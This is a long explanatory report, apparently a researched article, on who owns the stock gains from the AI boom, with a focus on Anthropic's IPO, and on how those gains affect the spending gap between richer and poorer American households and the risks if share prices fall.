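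The top 0.1 percent keeps more than half of its assets in stocks and mutual funds, worth $16.2 trillion. The rest of the top 1 percent has nine times as many households but owns only slightly more in stocks and funds, $16.7 trillion. It owns much more housing, $4.7 trillion against nearly $2 trillion for the top 0.1 percent, and house prices have risen more slowly than share prices. The Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026) gives the top 0.1 percent's stock and fund holdings as $13.3 trillion in the first quarter, so they grew by about $2.9 trillion in three months, or $21 million per household.

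A few people own a noticeable part of this wealth. Elon Musk's fortune is about $900 billion (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*), around a fifth of what the bottom half of American households owned in mid-2026. John D. Rockefeller's fortune peaked at about 2 percent of American GDP, which today would be roughly $600 billion.

Eric Zwick, an economist at the University of Chicago, points out two limits of the Fed's data. The Fed assumes that every group owns the same mix of stocks, so its figures can't show whether the top 0.1 percent owns more AI shares than other people do. It probably does, because many company founders belong to it, and in that case it gains more from a $10 rise in AI shares than the $2.50 in the table. The data also describe whoever is in the top 0.1 percent at the time, so some of the growth since 2019 comes from newcomers with huge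 gains replacing people whose companies did badly. Zwick thinks the split within the top 1 percent looks more like a result of recent shocks than a deep change in the economy, so it may not last.

### The record second quarter

The value of shares owned by American households rose from $63.3 trillion to $74.0 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Recent Developments* (2026). These figures include mutual funds and retirement plans, and a fairly small amount owned by charities and other nonprofits. The $10.7 trillion rise was the largest on record in dollars and made up most of the $12.8 trillion increase in household wealth that quarter, while houses added only $1.1 trillion.

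Krishna Guha, head of economics at the investment firm Evercore ISI, credits the AI boom and the profits investors expect from it. That is probably right as a broad explanation, but neither Guha nor the Fed gives a breakdown.

Part of the rise was a recovery. Share prices fell sharply in March, when conflict in the Middle East pushed up the price of oil (Fanzeres, 2026, *US Household Net Worth Posts Smallest Gain in a Year*). The Fed's latest figures show that household shares lost $1.2 trillion in value in the first quarter, so the first $1.2 trillion of the spring's gain only returned them to their value at the start of the year.

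SpaceX makes the figure even harder to interpret. Musk's rocket and satellite company, which also develops AI, listed on the stock market on June 12 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. The Fed's measure of shares also covers private corporations, so it should already have included SpaceX, though perhaps at a lower estimated value. How much of SpaceX's value comes from AI is a matter of opinion, as it is for Google, which earns large sums from AI but more from advertising.

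Household shares were worth $38.6 trillion at the end of 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and have nearly doubled since. If they had grown by 7 percent a year, a fairly ordinary rate, they would have reached about $49 trillion by mid-2026, roughly $25 trillion less than their actual value. AI may well be the largest single cause of the difference, but these figures can't prove it, and any exact percentage attributed to AI would be a guess. Shares also fell sharply in 2022, losing $7.8 trillion in the second quarter alone, so some recovery was likely anyway.

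AI doesn't drive share prices every quarter. From July to September, oil and gas companies, refiners and retailers did much to keep the American stock market slightly up.

### Who owned Anthropic

Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, shows more clearly how the gain reaches people. The company went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. That price valued it at about $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive later (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026). Counting only existing shares, it was worth about $1.1 trillion.

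| Holder | Value at $83 a share | Part of each $10 of Anthropic's value |
|---|---|---|
| Employees, excluding founders | $232 billion | $1.55 |
| Amazon | $161 billion | $1.07 |
| Google | $147 billion | $0.98 |
| The seven founders | about $140 billion | $0.93 |
| Buyers in the public offering | $93.5 billion | $0.62 |
| Everyone else | about $725 billion | $4.85 |

"Everyone else" includes more than 400 venture investors, none of whom owns more than 5 percent, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*. Amazon can also convert its loans to Anthropic into shares that would be worth another $128 billion, and "everyone else" probably includes those shares too.

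Amazon and Google are companies, so their gains belong to their shareholders. Lichtenberg (2026) calculates in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that the two had invested about $51 billion and had a paper profit of roughly $260 billion at the IPO price. Anyone with a fund that tracks the American stock market therefore owned a sliver of Anthropic long before it listed. About $2 of each $10 of Anthropic's value belongs to Amazon and Google, but if their shareholders resemble American shareholders in general, the bottom half of households gets only 2 to 4 cents of that $2.

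Venture funds invest other people's money, usually from pension funds, universities, foundations, foreign governments and wealthy families, and the managers keep part of the profit. Sound Ventures, a firm that the actor Ashton Kutcher co-founded, invested $435 million in Anthropic, and its stake was worth about $7 billion at the listing. If the managers keep a fifth of the profit, as is common, they get about $1.3 billion and their investors get the other $5.3 billion. If a nurse's pension fund were among those investors, she might benefit a little, or the gain might only reduce what her employer has to pay into the fund.

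Some of the gain goes to foreign investors. GIC, which invests the Singapore government's reserves, took part in one of Anthropic's private funding rounds, according to Allocations, a company that runs investment funds. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC bought shares alongside the IPO. The Fed's household accounts cover only Americans, so foreign owners' gains come on top of the $10.7 trillion.

Anthropic's founders may not keep most of their money. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that they have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price, and that Anthropic plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund. The pledges are not legally binding. The founders could give away their shares without losing control, because a company they organised holds a special share with 50.1 percent of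 the ordinary shareholder votes and no claim on profits (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). A separate trust chooses most of the board.

### What ordinary savers could buy

In March 2025, investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion. Twenty months later it was worth about 24 times as much. An early investor's return was smaller than that because the company issued many new shares, but still very large. Most Americans could not have bought in directly, because US securities rules generally reserve private share sales for institutions and for people with high incomes or at least $1 million of wealth besides their home.

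Small investors who bought on the open market when trading began on November 19 paid much more than buyers in the offering. The first trade was at $111.50, compared with $83 in the offering, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. By the following afternoon the price was about $85, so someone who had bought at the opening had lost nearly a quarter of their money. By December 1 the price was back above $110.

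SpaceX also grew into one of the world's most valuable companies before the public could buy its shares. Its June offering raised $75 billion at first and $85.7 billion in total.

OpenAI is still private. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* that its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that the company expected to be ready to list in 2027. It is trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). If it lists at close to these valuations, the public will again be buying after most of the growth from start-up to giant has happened. Public investors may still do well, though, and early investors in other start-ups lost everything.

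### Ten thousand early retirements

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, and their $232 billion averages $44 million each. People who joined early have far more, so the average overstates what a typical employee has. According to Hill.com estimates cited by Cameron, nearly every employee became a millionaire on paper, and up to 2,800, about half, have more than $10 million. The median employee therefore has roughly $10 million. Hill.com estimates that 600 have more than $100 million, while CNBC puts that number at 400 or more.

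People in Silicon Valley often repeat an estimate that the AI boom has made about 10,000 people rich enough to retire. This is a rough guess that depends on how much one thinks retirement costs. Someone with $10 million who spends 4 percent of it a year has $400,000 to live on, before tax. If $10 million is enough, Anthropic alone could account for more than a quarter of the 10,000, so the estimate is plausible once OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and other companies are included.

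Ten thousand people is still only about one for every 14,000 American households. They can push up house prices in San Francisco, and their sudden wealth helps explain why people there talk about a last chance to get rich. But the shares held by Anthropic's employees are worth about 0.3 percent of what American households own in shares, so the national wealth gap would be almost the same without them.

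Most of them also can't spend the money yet. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day of trading, and another 35 percent after the company reports its 2026 results. Many must wait until spring to sell most of their stock, and the price could be very different by then. Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford's business school, says that Anthropic has only just begun to make an operating profit, on thin margins, while committing hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), the share price rose from roughly $82 to more than $110 in the week before December 1. That added around $80 billion to the employees' holdings.

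Ordinary shareholders face a less dramatic version of the same risk. Shares made up a record 33 percent of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27 percent at the peak of the internet boom in 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). By mid-2026 the figure was 34 percent. If prices fell, the top 1 percent would bear about half of the losses, just as they received about half of the gains.

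## How much of the spending gap comes from AI-linked wealth?

Higher share prices have almost certainly widened the gap between rich and poor households' spending, and AI companies account for a large part of the rise in share prices. The size of this effect depends on how much of their gains shareholders spend. Estimates for the United States range from 1 to 5 cents a year for each extra dollar of share wealth. AI-linked shares explain about a sixth of the gap that opened after January 2023 if everyone spends 1 cent, and about two-thirds if everyone spends 4 cents.

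### Wages, prices and wealth

*Explaining the K‑Shaped Economy* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, tries to explain the results of the bank's earlier study of 200,000 shoppers. The same researchers compare how wages, prices and wealth have changed for richer and poorer households since 2023.

Wage growth doesn't explain the spending gap well. The researchers use the Atlanta Fed's wage tracker, which compares people's hourly pay with what they earned twelve months earlier. The lowest-paid quarter of workers had the smallest raises in the year before the post, but at times in 2023 and 2024 they had the largest. The gap had already opened by then, so small raises for these workers can't have started it, though they may have kept it open later.

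Inflation is a better explanation for the spending gap. Since late 2022, it has been above the national average for the bottom 40 percent of households by income, and near or below it for everyone else. The New York Fed adjusts each group's spending for that group's own inflation, so higher inflation for lower-income households directly widens the measured gap.

The biggest divergence was in wealth. After inflation, the net worth of the top 1 percent by income grew by more than 25 percent from early 2023, while that of the middle 40 percent grew by less than 10 percent. Most of the difference came from financial assets. But the net worth of the lowest-income fifth grew slightly faster than the middle's, even though low-income households' spending grew least. Wealth may therefore explain why spending grew faster among the rich, but not why low-income households' spending fell behind the middle's.

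What people bought is also consistent with a wealth effect. Most groups cut their real spending on food and petrol, while all three spent more on what the researchers call luxuries, meaning all other retail except cars. Someone whose shares have risen is more likely to buy a new sofa than extra bread. But a pay rise could have the same effect, and the researchers compare trends without estimating how much of the gap each cause explains.

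### The Federal Reserve's equation

A household whose shares rise in value can spend more by selling some of them, by borrowing more easily, or by keeping the shares and saving less of its pay. Kathy Bostjancic, chief economist at the insurer Nationwide, says in Marketplace's *A falling stock market could put a dent in consumer spending* (2026) that people who feel wealthier feel less need to save.

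Three Federal Reserve economists tried to measure the effect. Beach, Gamber and Moran (2025), in *Wealth Heterogeneity and Consumer Spending*, start with this equation for the whole country:

C = α(Y − T) + βW + T + ε

Here C is consumer spending, Y is income after tax, T is government benefits, W is household wealth and ε is whatever the equation fails to explain. The first coefficient, α, is the part of non-benefit income that people spend. The second, β, is the propensity to consume out of wealth. The economists assume that households spend all of their benefits, which is roughly true in the data. Because spending, income and wealth all grow over time, they divide through by non-benefit income before estimating anything:

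(C − T) / (Y − T) = α + β × W / (Y − T) + error

Using data from 1964 to 2011, α is estimated at about 65 cents per dollar of income and β at 3.5 cents per dollar of wealth. For a country with non-benefit income of 100, benefits of 20 and wealth of 600, the equation predicts spending of 106, made up of 65 from income, 21 from wealth and 20 from benefits. If higher share and house prices raise wealth by 10 percent, to 660, predicted spending rises by 2.1.

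The equation predicted spending well until about 2012. From 2012 to 2019, Americans spent about 4.5 percent less than it predicted from their income and wealth. When the economists let β change in 2012, it fell from 3.3 cents to 2.7 cents.

They suspected that the reason was who owned the wealth. To test this they split W into the wealth of the top fifth of households by income and the wealth of everyone else, and gave each its own coefficient. An extra dollar owned by the top fifth went with only 0.8 cents of extra spending a year. An extra dollar owned by anyone else went with 7.5 cents. The overall figure is then an average, weighted by s, the top fifth's share of all wealth:

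β = s × 0.8 + (1 − s) × 7.5

If the top fifth owns 60 percent of wealth, the average is 0.48 + 3.00, or about 3.5 cents. If it owns 70 percent, the average is 0.56 + 2.25, or about 2.8 cents. The average falls because more of the wealth belongs to people who spend little of any increase, even though nobody in the example has become more careful with money. The top fifth's actual share rose by about 10 percentage points between 1989 and 2024. Beach and colleagues find that the change in ownership accounts for about 94 percent of the decline in β between 1989 and 2019.

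They also estimated that an extra dollar of housing wealth went with just over 5 cents of spending, and an extra dollar in shares with just over 1 cent. Almost half of that difference arises because richer households own most of the shares. The rest may come from differences in the cost of selling each asset, or in how long people expect its gains to last.

The 7.5-cent figure may be too high. The economists themselves call it relatively large, and their equation has no term for credit. The estimate uses 119 quarters of national data that include the 2008 housing crash, when many families lost the value in their homes and the ability to borrow at the same time. In *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?*, Bigot and Espic (2026) of the Banque de France, France's central bank, included credit growth in a similar model of American spending and found no significant short-term effect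 from house prices. Some of the apparently strong response to wealth among ordinary households may therefore be a response to easier or tighter borrowing.

### Estimates up to five times higher

Analysts who follow the AI boom mostly use larger numbers. In October 2025 JPMorgan's Abiel Reinhart and Michael Feroli estimated that 30 AI-linked stocks had made American households $5.2 trillion richer in a year. According to Axios' *JPMorgan*, they expected this to add $180 billion, or 0.9 percent, to annual consumer spending, which is about 3.5 cents per dollar of new wealth. They said the effect could be larger if enthusiasm about AI was also holding up other shares or house prices.

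Samuel Tombs found no rise in the top fifth's share of spending, but he thinks technology stocks affect total spending. He and his Pantheon colleague Oliver Allen estimated that households' holdings in the "Magnificent Seven", a group of very large technology companies, gained $3.8 trillion in 2025. Edwards (2026), in *AI capex and the ‘wealth effect’ from tech stocks*, reports their estimate that this added 0.4 percentage points to consumption growth and 0.3 points to GDP growth in the fourth quarter. This implies that households spent a little over 2 cents for each dollar of gains.

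The forecasting firm Oxford Economics has used a higher figure, though it has since lowered it. In November 2025 one of its economists, Bernard Yaros, assumed that each extra dollar of share wealth adds 5 cents to spending, and estimated that a year of technology gains would add nearly $250 billion, according to Fortune (2025). By September 2026 the firm was using 4 cents for shares and 2 cents for housing, according to its *US Wealth effects are a major swing factor for the consumer outlook* (2026). It estimated that wealth had added an average of 0.4 percentage points to spending growth during the current expansion, and found that spending on non-essentials responds most, which fits the New York Fed's finding about luxuries.

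Moody's assumes that households spend an extra 5 cents for each dollar their shares gain and 7 cents for each dollar their homes gain. The bank Northern Trust applied these figures to a two-year rise of $19 trillion in financial assets and $4 trillion in home values, and got more than $1 trillion of extra consumption. That is hard to believe, because it is about as much as all the growth in real consumer spending over two ordinary years, so pay rises and population growth would have added almost nothing.

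The consultancy RSM's estimate is at the low end, at 1.2 to 1.7 cents per dollar. It is based on studies of how much each income group spends out of its gains. At that rate, a 10 percent rise in share prices, worth $5.4 trillion, would add only $60 billion to $90 billion to spending.

The table applies each estimate to the same gain of $11 trillion, roughly what American households made on their shares in the second quarter of 2026. Consumer spending was running at about $22.5 trillion a year. The Pantheon and JPMorgan figures are the propensities implied by their results. The Bigot and Espic figure comes from the economist Menzie Chinn, in Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026).

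| Estimate | Extra spending per dollar of share gains | Extra spending from $11 trillion | Share of all consumer spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach and colleagues | about 1 cent | $110 billion | 0.5% |
| RSM | 1.2 to 1.7 cents | $130 billion to $190 billion | 0.6% to 0.8% |
| Pantheon | just over 2 cents | about $240 billion | 1.1% |
| Bigot and Espic | about 2.7 cents | $300 billion | 1.3% |
| JPMorgan | about 3.5 cents | $380 billion | 1.7% |
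| Oxford Economics | 4 cents | $440 billion | 2.0% |
| Moody's | 5 cents | $550 billion | 2.4% |

Real consumer spending grew by 2.5 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If people spent 1 cent of each dollar they gained, one quarter's share gains would add spending equal to a fifth of that growth. At 4 cents, they would add four-fifths. The $11 trillion gain includes all shares, not only those of AI companies, and people take time to adjust their spending. Troise and Veiga (2026) reported in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* that the S&P 500 was more than 10 percent below its October record on November 20, so some of the gain had been lost by then.

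Estimates of wealth's share of consumption growth range from a modest part to half, but they conflict less than they seem to, partly because analysts measure growth differently. Bigot and Espic attribute about half of 2025's growth to rising wealth, and Krishna Guha of Evercore gave the same fraction in autumn 2026, according to Peck and Phillips. JPMorgan's economists said AI shares contributed a minority of the growth, but they compared their 0.9 percent with a 5.6 percent rise in spending that included inflation. Bigot and Espic were explaining real growth of 2.1 percent. Measured against real growth, JPMorgan's figure would be about two-fifths, and it covers the shares of only 30 companies.

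Using an estimate for all wealth to predict spending from share gains also causes confusion. In Econbrowser's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026), Chinn applies Beach and colleagues' estimate for all wealth, 2.6 cents of spending per dollar, to a $3 trillion change in share values and gets about $80 billion of spending. Beach and colleagues' separate estimate for shares would give little more than $30 billion.

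### Less spending per dollar, many more dollars

If the Fed economists are right, growing inequality weakens the wealth effect. Chinn reads their estimates as showing a fall from about 3.4 cents of spending per extra dollar of wealth in 2000 to 2.6 cents in 2019. Each dollar of stock market gains should then raise spending less today than it did during the internet boom.

Rich shareholders can spend a tiny fraction of their gains and still noticeably raise national spending, because the gains have grown much faster than the propensity to spend them has fallen. The record gain of spring 2026 equaled nearly half of a year's consumer spending, so spending even 1 cent of each dollar gained adds about half a percent to the year's total. A gain equal to a tenth of annual spending would have the same effect only if shareholders spent 5 cents of each dollar.

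This is why Bigot and Espic can conclude that consumption has become more sensitive to financial markets, even though they use the same split between the top fifth and everyone else. They model quarterly spending growth using income, benefits, credit, unemployment and share prices, plus a term that pulls spending back towards its long-run relationship with income and wealth. They estimated the model on data from 1990 to 2019 and then applied it to later years. The contribution of wealth in 2025 was close to its level just before the 2008 financial crisis. They attribute the growth in this contribution since the early 1990s to bigger swings in asset prices and to households keeping more of their savings in financial assets. Shares made up nearly 40 percent of gross household wealth in the United States in 2025, compared with 15 percent in France.

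Oxford Economics disagrees about the propensity itself. Its *US Consumers still riding the “wealth effect” coattails* (2025) describes wealth effects as having strengthened over 15 years, and Yaros put the figure for shares at under 2 cents in 2010. One of his reasons is that digital media make people react faster to market news. Data from more than 20 million JPMorgan Chase accounts offer some support for a stronger effect. The share of people taking more out of their investment accounts than they put in has doubled since 2019, with richer people over 65 leading the increase. Retired people live partly off their investments, so an ageing country could well spend more of each dollar of wealth. But people may put the money they withdraw into a savings account or a house instead of spending it.

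Part of the disagreement probably comes from the years each side studied. Beach and colleagues estimated their split from data ending in 2019. After that, the government sent out large pandemic payments, share prices jumped and spending recovered, all within about two years. An analyst who includes those years could easily credit the stock market with spending that the payments caused.

### Why the cause is hard to prove

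Share prices and spending can rise together for reasons unrelated to wealth, which is a problem for all the national estimates. Suppose people expect AI to make the economy grow faster. Investors bid up shares because they expect higher profits, and an accountant who owns no shares buys a new car because she expects a bigger salary. An economist looking at the totals would see car sales rise after share prices, and might wrongly attribute her purchase to the wealth effect. Chinn makes the related point that the same high expectations drive both AI investment and share prices. Strong consumer spending can also push up share prices by raising profits.

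In *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (2021), Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek tried to get round this by comparing places. When share prices rise nationally, an area whose residents own many shares gains more wealth than one whose residents own few, although people in both areas hear the same economic news. If local shops and restaurants then hire more staff in the first area, extra wealth is a likely cause. They estimated that each extra dollar of stock wealth raises spending by about 3 cents.

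That is better evidence than a national correlation, and the main reason to take figures around 3 cents seriously. But it may not apply to the AI boom. The study covers an earlier period, and in San Francisco today the people whose shares are soaring often work in the industry that is raising pay. Comparing the city with a town that has neither would mix the effect of share gains with the effect of higher pay.

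Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, thinks the effect has shrunk since the pandemic to about 1 cent per dollar gained. According to Baker (2026), in *Mysteries of the AI Bubble*, Furman argues that consumption is not an especially large share of GDP. If shareholders had spent 3 cents of every dollar they gained over five years of soaring share prices, the extra spending should be easy to see.

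Dean Baker, an economist who has long warned of an AI bubble, suggests that the missing spending may be in housing. Statisticians count a home purchase as investment, and in consumption they include the rent the home would fetch rather than the mortgage payments. Since the pandemic, the cost of buying has risen about 20 percent more than rents. If owners think of that extra cost as spending, they may have spent some of their gains in a way that the consumption figures miss. Twenty percent of the rent that statisticians assign to owners is $530 billion, or 1.6 percent of GDP. Counting it as consumption would bring the effect much closer to 3 cents.

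Baker calls this speculative, and the $530 billion is probably too high. Most American homeowners have fixed-rate mortgages, so later price increases haven't raised the loan payments of those who bought before 2020. His calculation applies the extra 20 percent to them too.

Spending by shareholders can also crowd out other spending. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate the boom's effects. In the model, data centres alone raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the equipment is imported. Data centres and the stock market boom together raised it by about 0.6 percent. The Fed responds to the extra demand in the model by raising interest rates, which holds back housing and other investment that depends on borrowing. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, judges that share wealth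 has supported demand more than AI investment has. Neither analysis shows how the extra spending divides between rich and poor.

### The AI part of the gap

A rough calculation can connect these estimates to the gap the New York Fed found. American households' shares gained about $25 trillion between the end of 2022 and early 2026. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American listed companies since ChatGPT came out, so roughly $10 trillion of households' gain is linked to AI. The calculation assumes that the top fifth of households by income received $9 trillion of this and everyone else $1 trillion, and that the top fifth does 40 percent of all consumer spending, as Pantheon estimates.

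| Assumed extra spending per dollar | Rise in the top fifth's spending | Rise in everyone else's spending | Added to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent for all households | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.9 points |
| 4 cents for all households | 4.0% | 0.3% | 3.7 points |
| 0.8 cents for the top fifth, 7.5 cents for others | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.2 points |

High-income households' real retail spending grew a little over 5 percentage points more than everyone else's between January 2023 and March 2026. Gains on AI-linked shares would account for about a sixth of that gap if households spent 1 cent of each dollar gained, and about two-thirds if they spent 4 cents.

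If ordinary households spend 7.5 cents of each extra dollar, as in the last row, their small holdings generate about as much new spending as the top fifth's much larger ones, and the boom hardly widens the gap. For shares, this probably understates the widening, because the 7.5 cents describes all kinds of wealth, and much of what ordinary households have in the stock market is in retirement accounts, which are costly to draw on early.

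The groups don't match exactly either. The New York Fed's high-income group covers about three in ten households, and its data miss much of what the very richest buy. Luxury retail spending may respond more to wealth than overall spending does. Not all of the seven companies' gains come from AI, but hopes for AI have also raised the value of other companies. Consumption is no higher as a share of GDP than before, so within the range of a sixth to two-thirds, the share of the gap that comes from AI-linked wealth seems more likely to be near the bottom than the top.

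Matthew Klein (2025), who writes the economics newsletter *The Overshoot*, argued in October 2025 that rich consumers' contribution to growth was not unusually large, and that fears of a boom dependent on share prices were misplaced. Bank of America's card data from the summer of 2026 gave this view some support. The gap between higher- and lower-income households narrowed from May, even though share prices had just had their best quarter on record in dollar terms. A wealth effect strong enough to explain most of the gap should have widened it, unless the effect was slow to arrive or the weak base for comparison hid it. Only the top 5 percent of earners kept pulling ahead, and a large wealth effect remains plausible among them because they own so many shares.

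## What happens if rich households stop spending?

A large fall in share prices is the most likely reason for rich Americans to spend less, and it would probably cause a recession if investment in AI fell at the same time. Sudden layoffs of well-paid office workers could also cause a recession, although the government and the Federal Reserve could limit the damage. If most people became permanently too poor to buy much, the economy could still grow because the owners of the machines could buy from one another. The owners' need for customers therefore gives everyone else little protection.

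### If share prices fall

If people spend more when their shares rise, they should spend less when their shares fall. In *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, Mitra and Rapach (2026) ask how much less. They treat a drop of 25 percent or more in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, as a serious fall. The index has had five drops of more than 25 percent since the mid-twentieth century.

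Some people see reasons to worry about another sharp fall in share prices. The ratio of share prices to companies' average past profits is approaching levels last seen at the peak of the internet boom. Companies are also investing enormous sums in AI, and share prices could drop quickly if investors lost faith in it.

Their estimate combines what households own, how much of it is in shares, and how much households change their spending for each dollar of share wealth. They find that national spending responds more strongly to share prices than it used to. For falls of 25, 35 and 50 percent in the S&P 500, they project drops in real consumption that are "sizable by historical standards" and have important implications for the business cycle.

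The table gives a rough idea of the amounts, based on the $74 trillion of shares that households held in mid-2026. It assumes that all of these shares fall as much as the index, and uses low, middle and high estimates of how much spending people cut for each dollar they lose. These figures are not the Atlanta economists' projections.

| Fall in share prices | Loss to households | Drop in consumer spending at 1 cent | At 2 cents | At 4 cents |
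|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $18.5 trillion | 0.8% | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| 35% | $25.9 trillion | 1.2% | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| 50% | $37 trillion | 1.6% | 3.3% | 6.6% |

Real consumer spending has recently grown about 2.5 percent a year. If households cut spending by 2 cents for each dollar of wealth they lose, a 25 percent crash would erase most of a year's growth and a 50 percent crash would make spending shrink.

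The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) made a milder estimate in early 2026 in *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.* Share prices were about 40 times company earnings. If that ratio fell to 30, slightly above its long-run average, and earnings stayed the same, share prices would fall by a quarter. Households held $40 trillion in shares by EPI's estimate, so they would lose $10 trillion. If they spent 2 cents less for each dollar lost, their spending would fall by $200 billion, or 0.65 percent of GDP. EPI thinks an otherwise healthy economy could probably absorb that without a recession.

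Much of the difference comes from the starting figure, as the Federal Reserve's $74 trillion is later and broader. A 25 percent fall from that level would cut spending by $370 billion, or about 1.1 percent of GDP, if households still spent 2 cents less for each dollar lost.

EPI also explains why an AI crash should do less harm than the crash of 2008. Relative to the size of the economy, the $10 trillion loss it considers is about half of what households lost then. Half of the earlier loss was in housing, and people cut their spending two or three times as much for a dollar lost on a house as for a dollar lost on shares. Debt made the 2008 crash worse because lenders had relied on house prices to secure their loans and couldn't pay their own debts when borrowers stopped paying. When internet companies failed in 2001, most of the losses fell on their shareholders. AI companies had so far paid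 for most of their data centres out of profits, though EPI acknowledges reports of growing debt and less transparent deals.

Others expect worse. Baker assumes that stock prices fall 30 percent and that people spend 3 cents less for each dollar of wealth they lose, which takes $720 billion out of annual spending, a bit more than 2 percent of GDP. He thinks this and a collapse in AI investment would almost certainly cause a recession. He also expects buyers for expensive houses to disappear, and the resulting fall in house prices to reduce spending further. *The Economist*, in an article reprinted by The Nightly as *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand*, calculates that a fall like the dotcom bust would cut spending by 1.6 percent of GDP, enough to tip a country with an already weak job market into recession.

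A collapse in AI investment would directly reduce American GDP by less than the investment lost, because much of the equipment is imported. If a company cancels a $10 billion data centre that would have contained $6 billion of imported chips, American GDP loses $4 billion directly. Menzie Chinn makes this point on Econbrowser, and calculates that if the stock market failed to recover from its autumn losses by the end of 2026, consumption would slow, but not enough to make GDP shrink. But he warns that a disorderly fall in the market would create uncertainty, which reduces spending, and concludes that the outcome is unclear.

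The main danger is that AI investment and the spending that comes from share gains would fall together. EPI's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* estimates that the two are adding more than a percentage point to GDP growth. Both depend on investors expecting large profits from AI. If those expectations collapsed, companies would stop building at about the same time as shareholders cut their spending. A 25 percent fall in share prices might then be enough to cause a recession, even if it would not be enough alone. Bigot and Espic add that banks might lend less and households might lose confidence, but the table includes neither effect.

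People who own no shares would also suffer. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues compared local areas and found that rising share prices created jobs in businesses that serve local customers, but not in industries that sell to the rest of the country. They calculate that a 20 percent rise in share prices increases the nation's total pay by at least 1.7 percent, unless the central bank counteracts it. If a fall has the opposite effect, a waiter with no savings could lose his job because his customers' portfolios have shrunk. The Federal Reserve could prevent some of this by cutting interest rates.

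### If well-paid workers lose their jobs

In the scenario that alarmed Wall Street in February 2026, the economy collapses because AI works too well. Citrini and Shah (2026), in *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, wrote a fictional memo dated June 2028 that looks back on two years of disaster. Citrini Research is a small investment research firm, and it presented the memo as a thought exercise, not a forecast. The story goes roughly like this:

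1. In early 2026, companies begin replacing office workers with AI. Their costs fall, profits beat expectations and share prices soar. By October the S&P 500 is close to 8,000.
2. The companies spend what they saved on pay on more AI, which gets better and replaces more people.
3. The people losing their jobs are among the country's best-paid workers and biggest spenders. They cut back, and sales weaken.
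4. Companies respond to weak sales by cutting more staff and buying more AI to protect their profits, which weakens sales again. Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) reports that the memo describes this as a loop with "no natural brake".
5. AI also destroys the business of many software companies and middlemen. Losses spread from private credit, meaning loans made by investment funds instead of banks, to life insurers and the mortgage market, according to Wallstreetcn's *From the "June 2028 Research Report"* (2026).
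6. A recession begins in the second quarter of 2027. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 is 38 percent below its peak.

In the memo, productivity meanwhile grows at its fastest rate since the 1950s, according to Carson Group's *Will AI Lead to a Productivity Boom*. Citrini and Shah call the result "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches the households that used to earn the money.

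The essay came out on a Sunday, and IBM's shares fell by about 13 percent the next day. Bloomberg Government's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

Replies to the memo came within days. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the trading firm saw the real crisis as ignorance of how economies work. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (hybridhorizons, 2026) calls Ghost GDP "the ghost that wasn't there". *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE BOOM* (michaelxbloch) accepts that AI will be as capable as the memo assumes, but describes a scenario in which this is good for the economy.

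There is good reason to doubt that GDP can keep booming for long while nobody is buying. Every dollar of output is also a dollar of somebody's income. Suppose a bank replaces 100 analysts, who cost it $15 million a year, with AI that costs $5 million. The $5 million pays for chips, electricity and the AI company's staff. The other $10 million goes to the bank's shareholders, or to its customers if competition forces it to lower its fees. Total demand falls only if these people together spend less of the money than the analysts did. If they do, goods go unsold and firms produce less, so GDP falls too.

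Rich households might well spend less in the short run. Rich shareholders save much of any extra income, and some of the money for chips goes to Taiwan. Economists usually answer that the gains get spent eventually and create jobs elsewhere. EPI gives the example of manufacturing, where rising productivity has reduced jobs but made goods cheaper, leaving people with more money for other things. If the gains aren't spent, EPI says, the government and the central bank should boost spending until they are.

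The memo leaves out several forces that could slow the downturn. As unemployment rises, tax bills automatically fall and benefit payments rise, and the Federal Reserve can cut interest rates. A shrinking market also gives companies less reason to expand, and if they all rush to buy computing power, its price goes up. But these forces could be too weak. EPI argues that the automatic tax and benefit changes in the United States are already weak, and unemployment benefits replace only a small part of a professional's salary.

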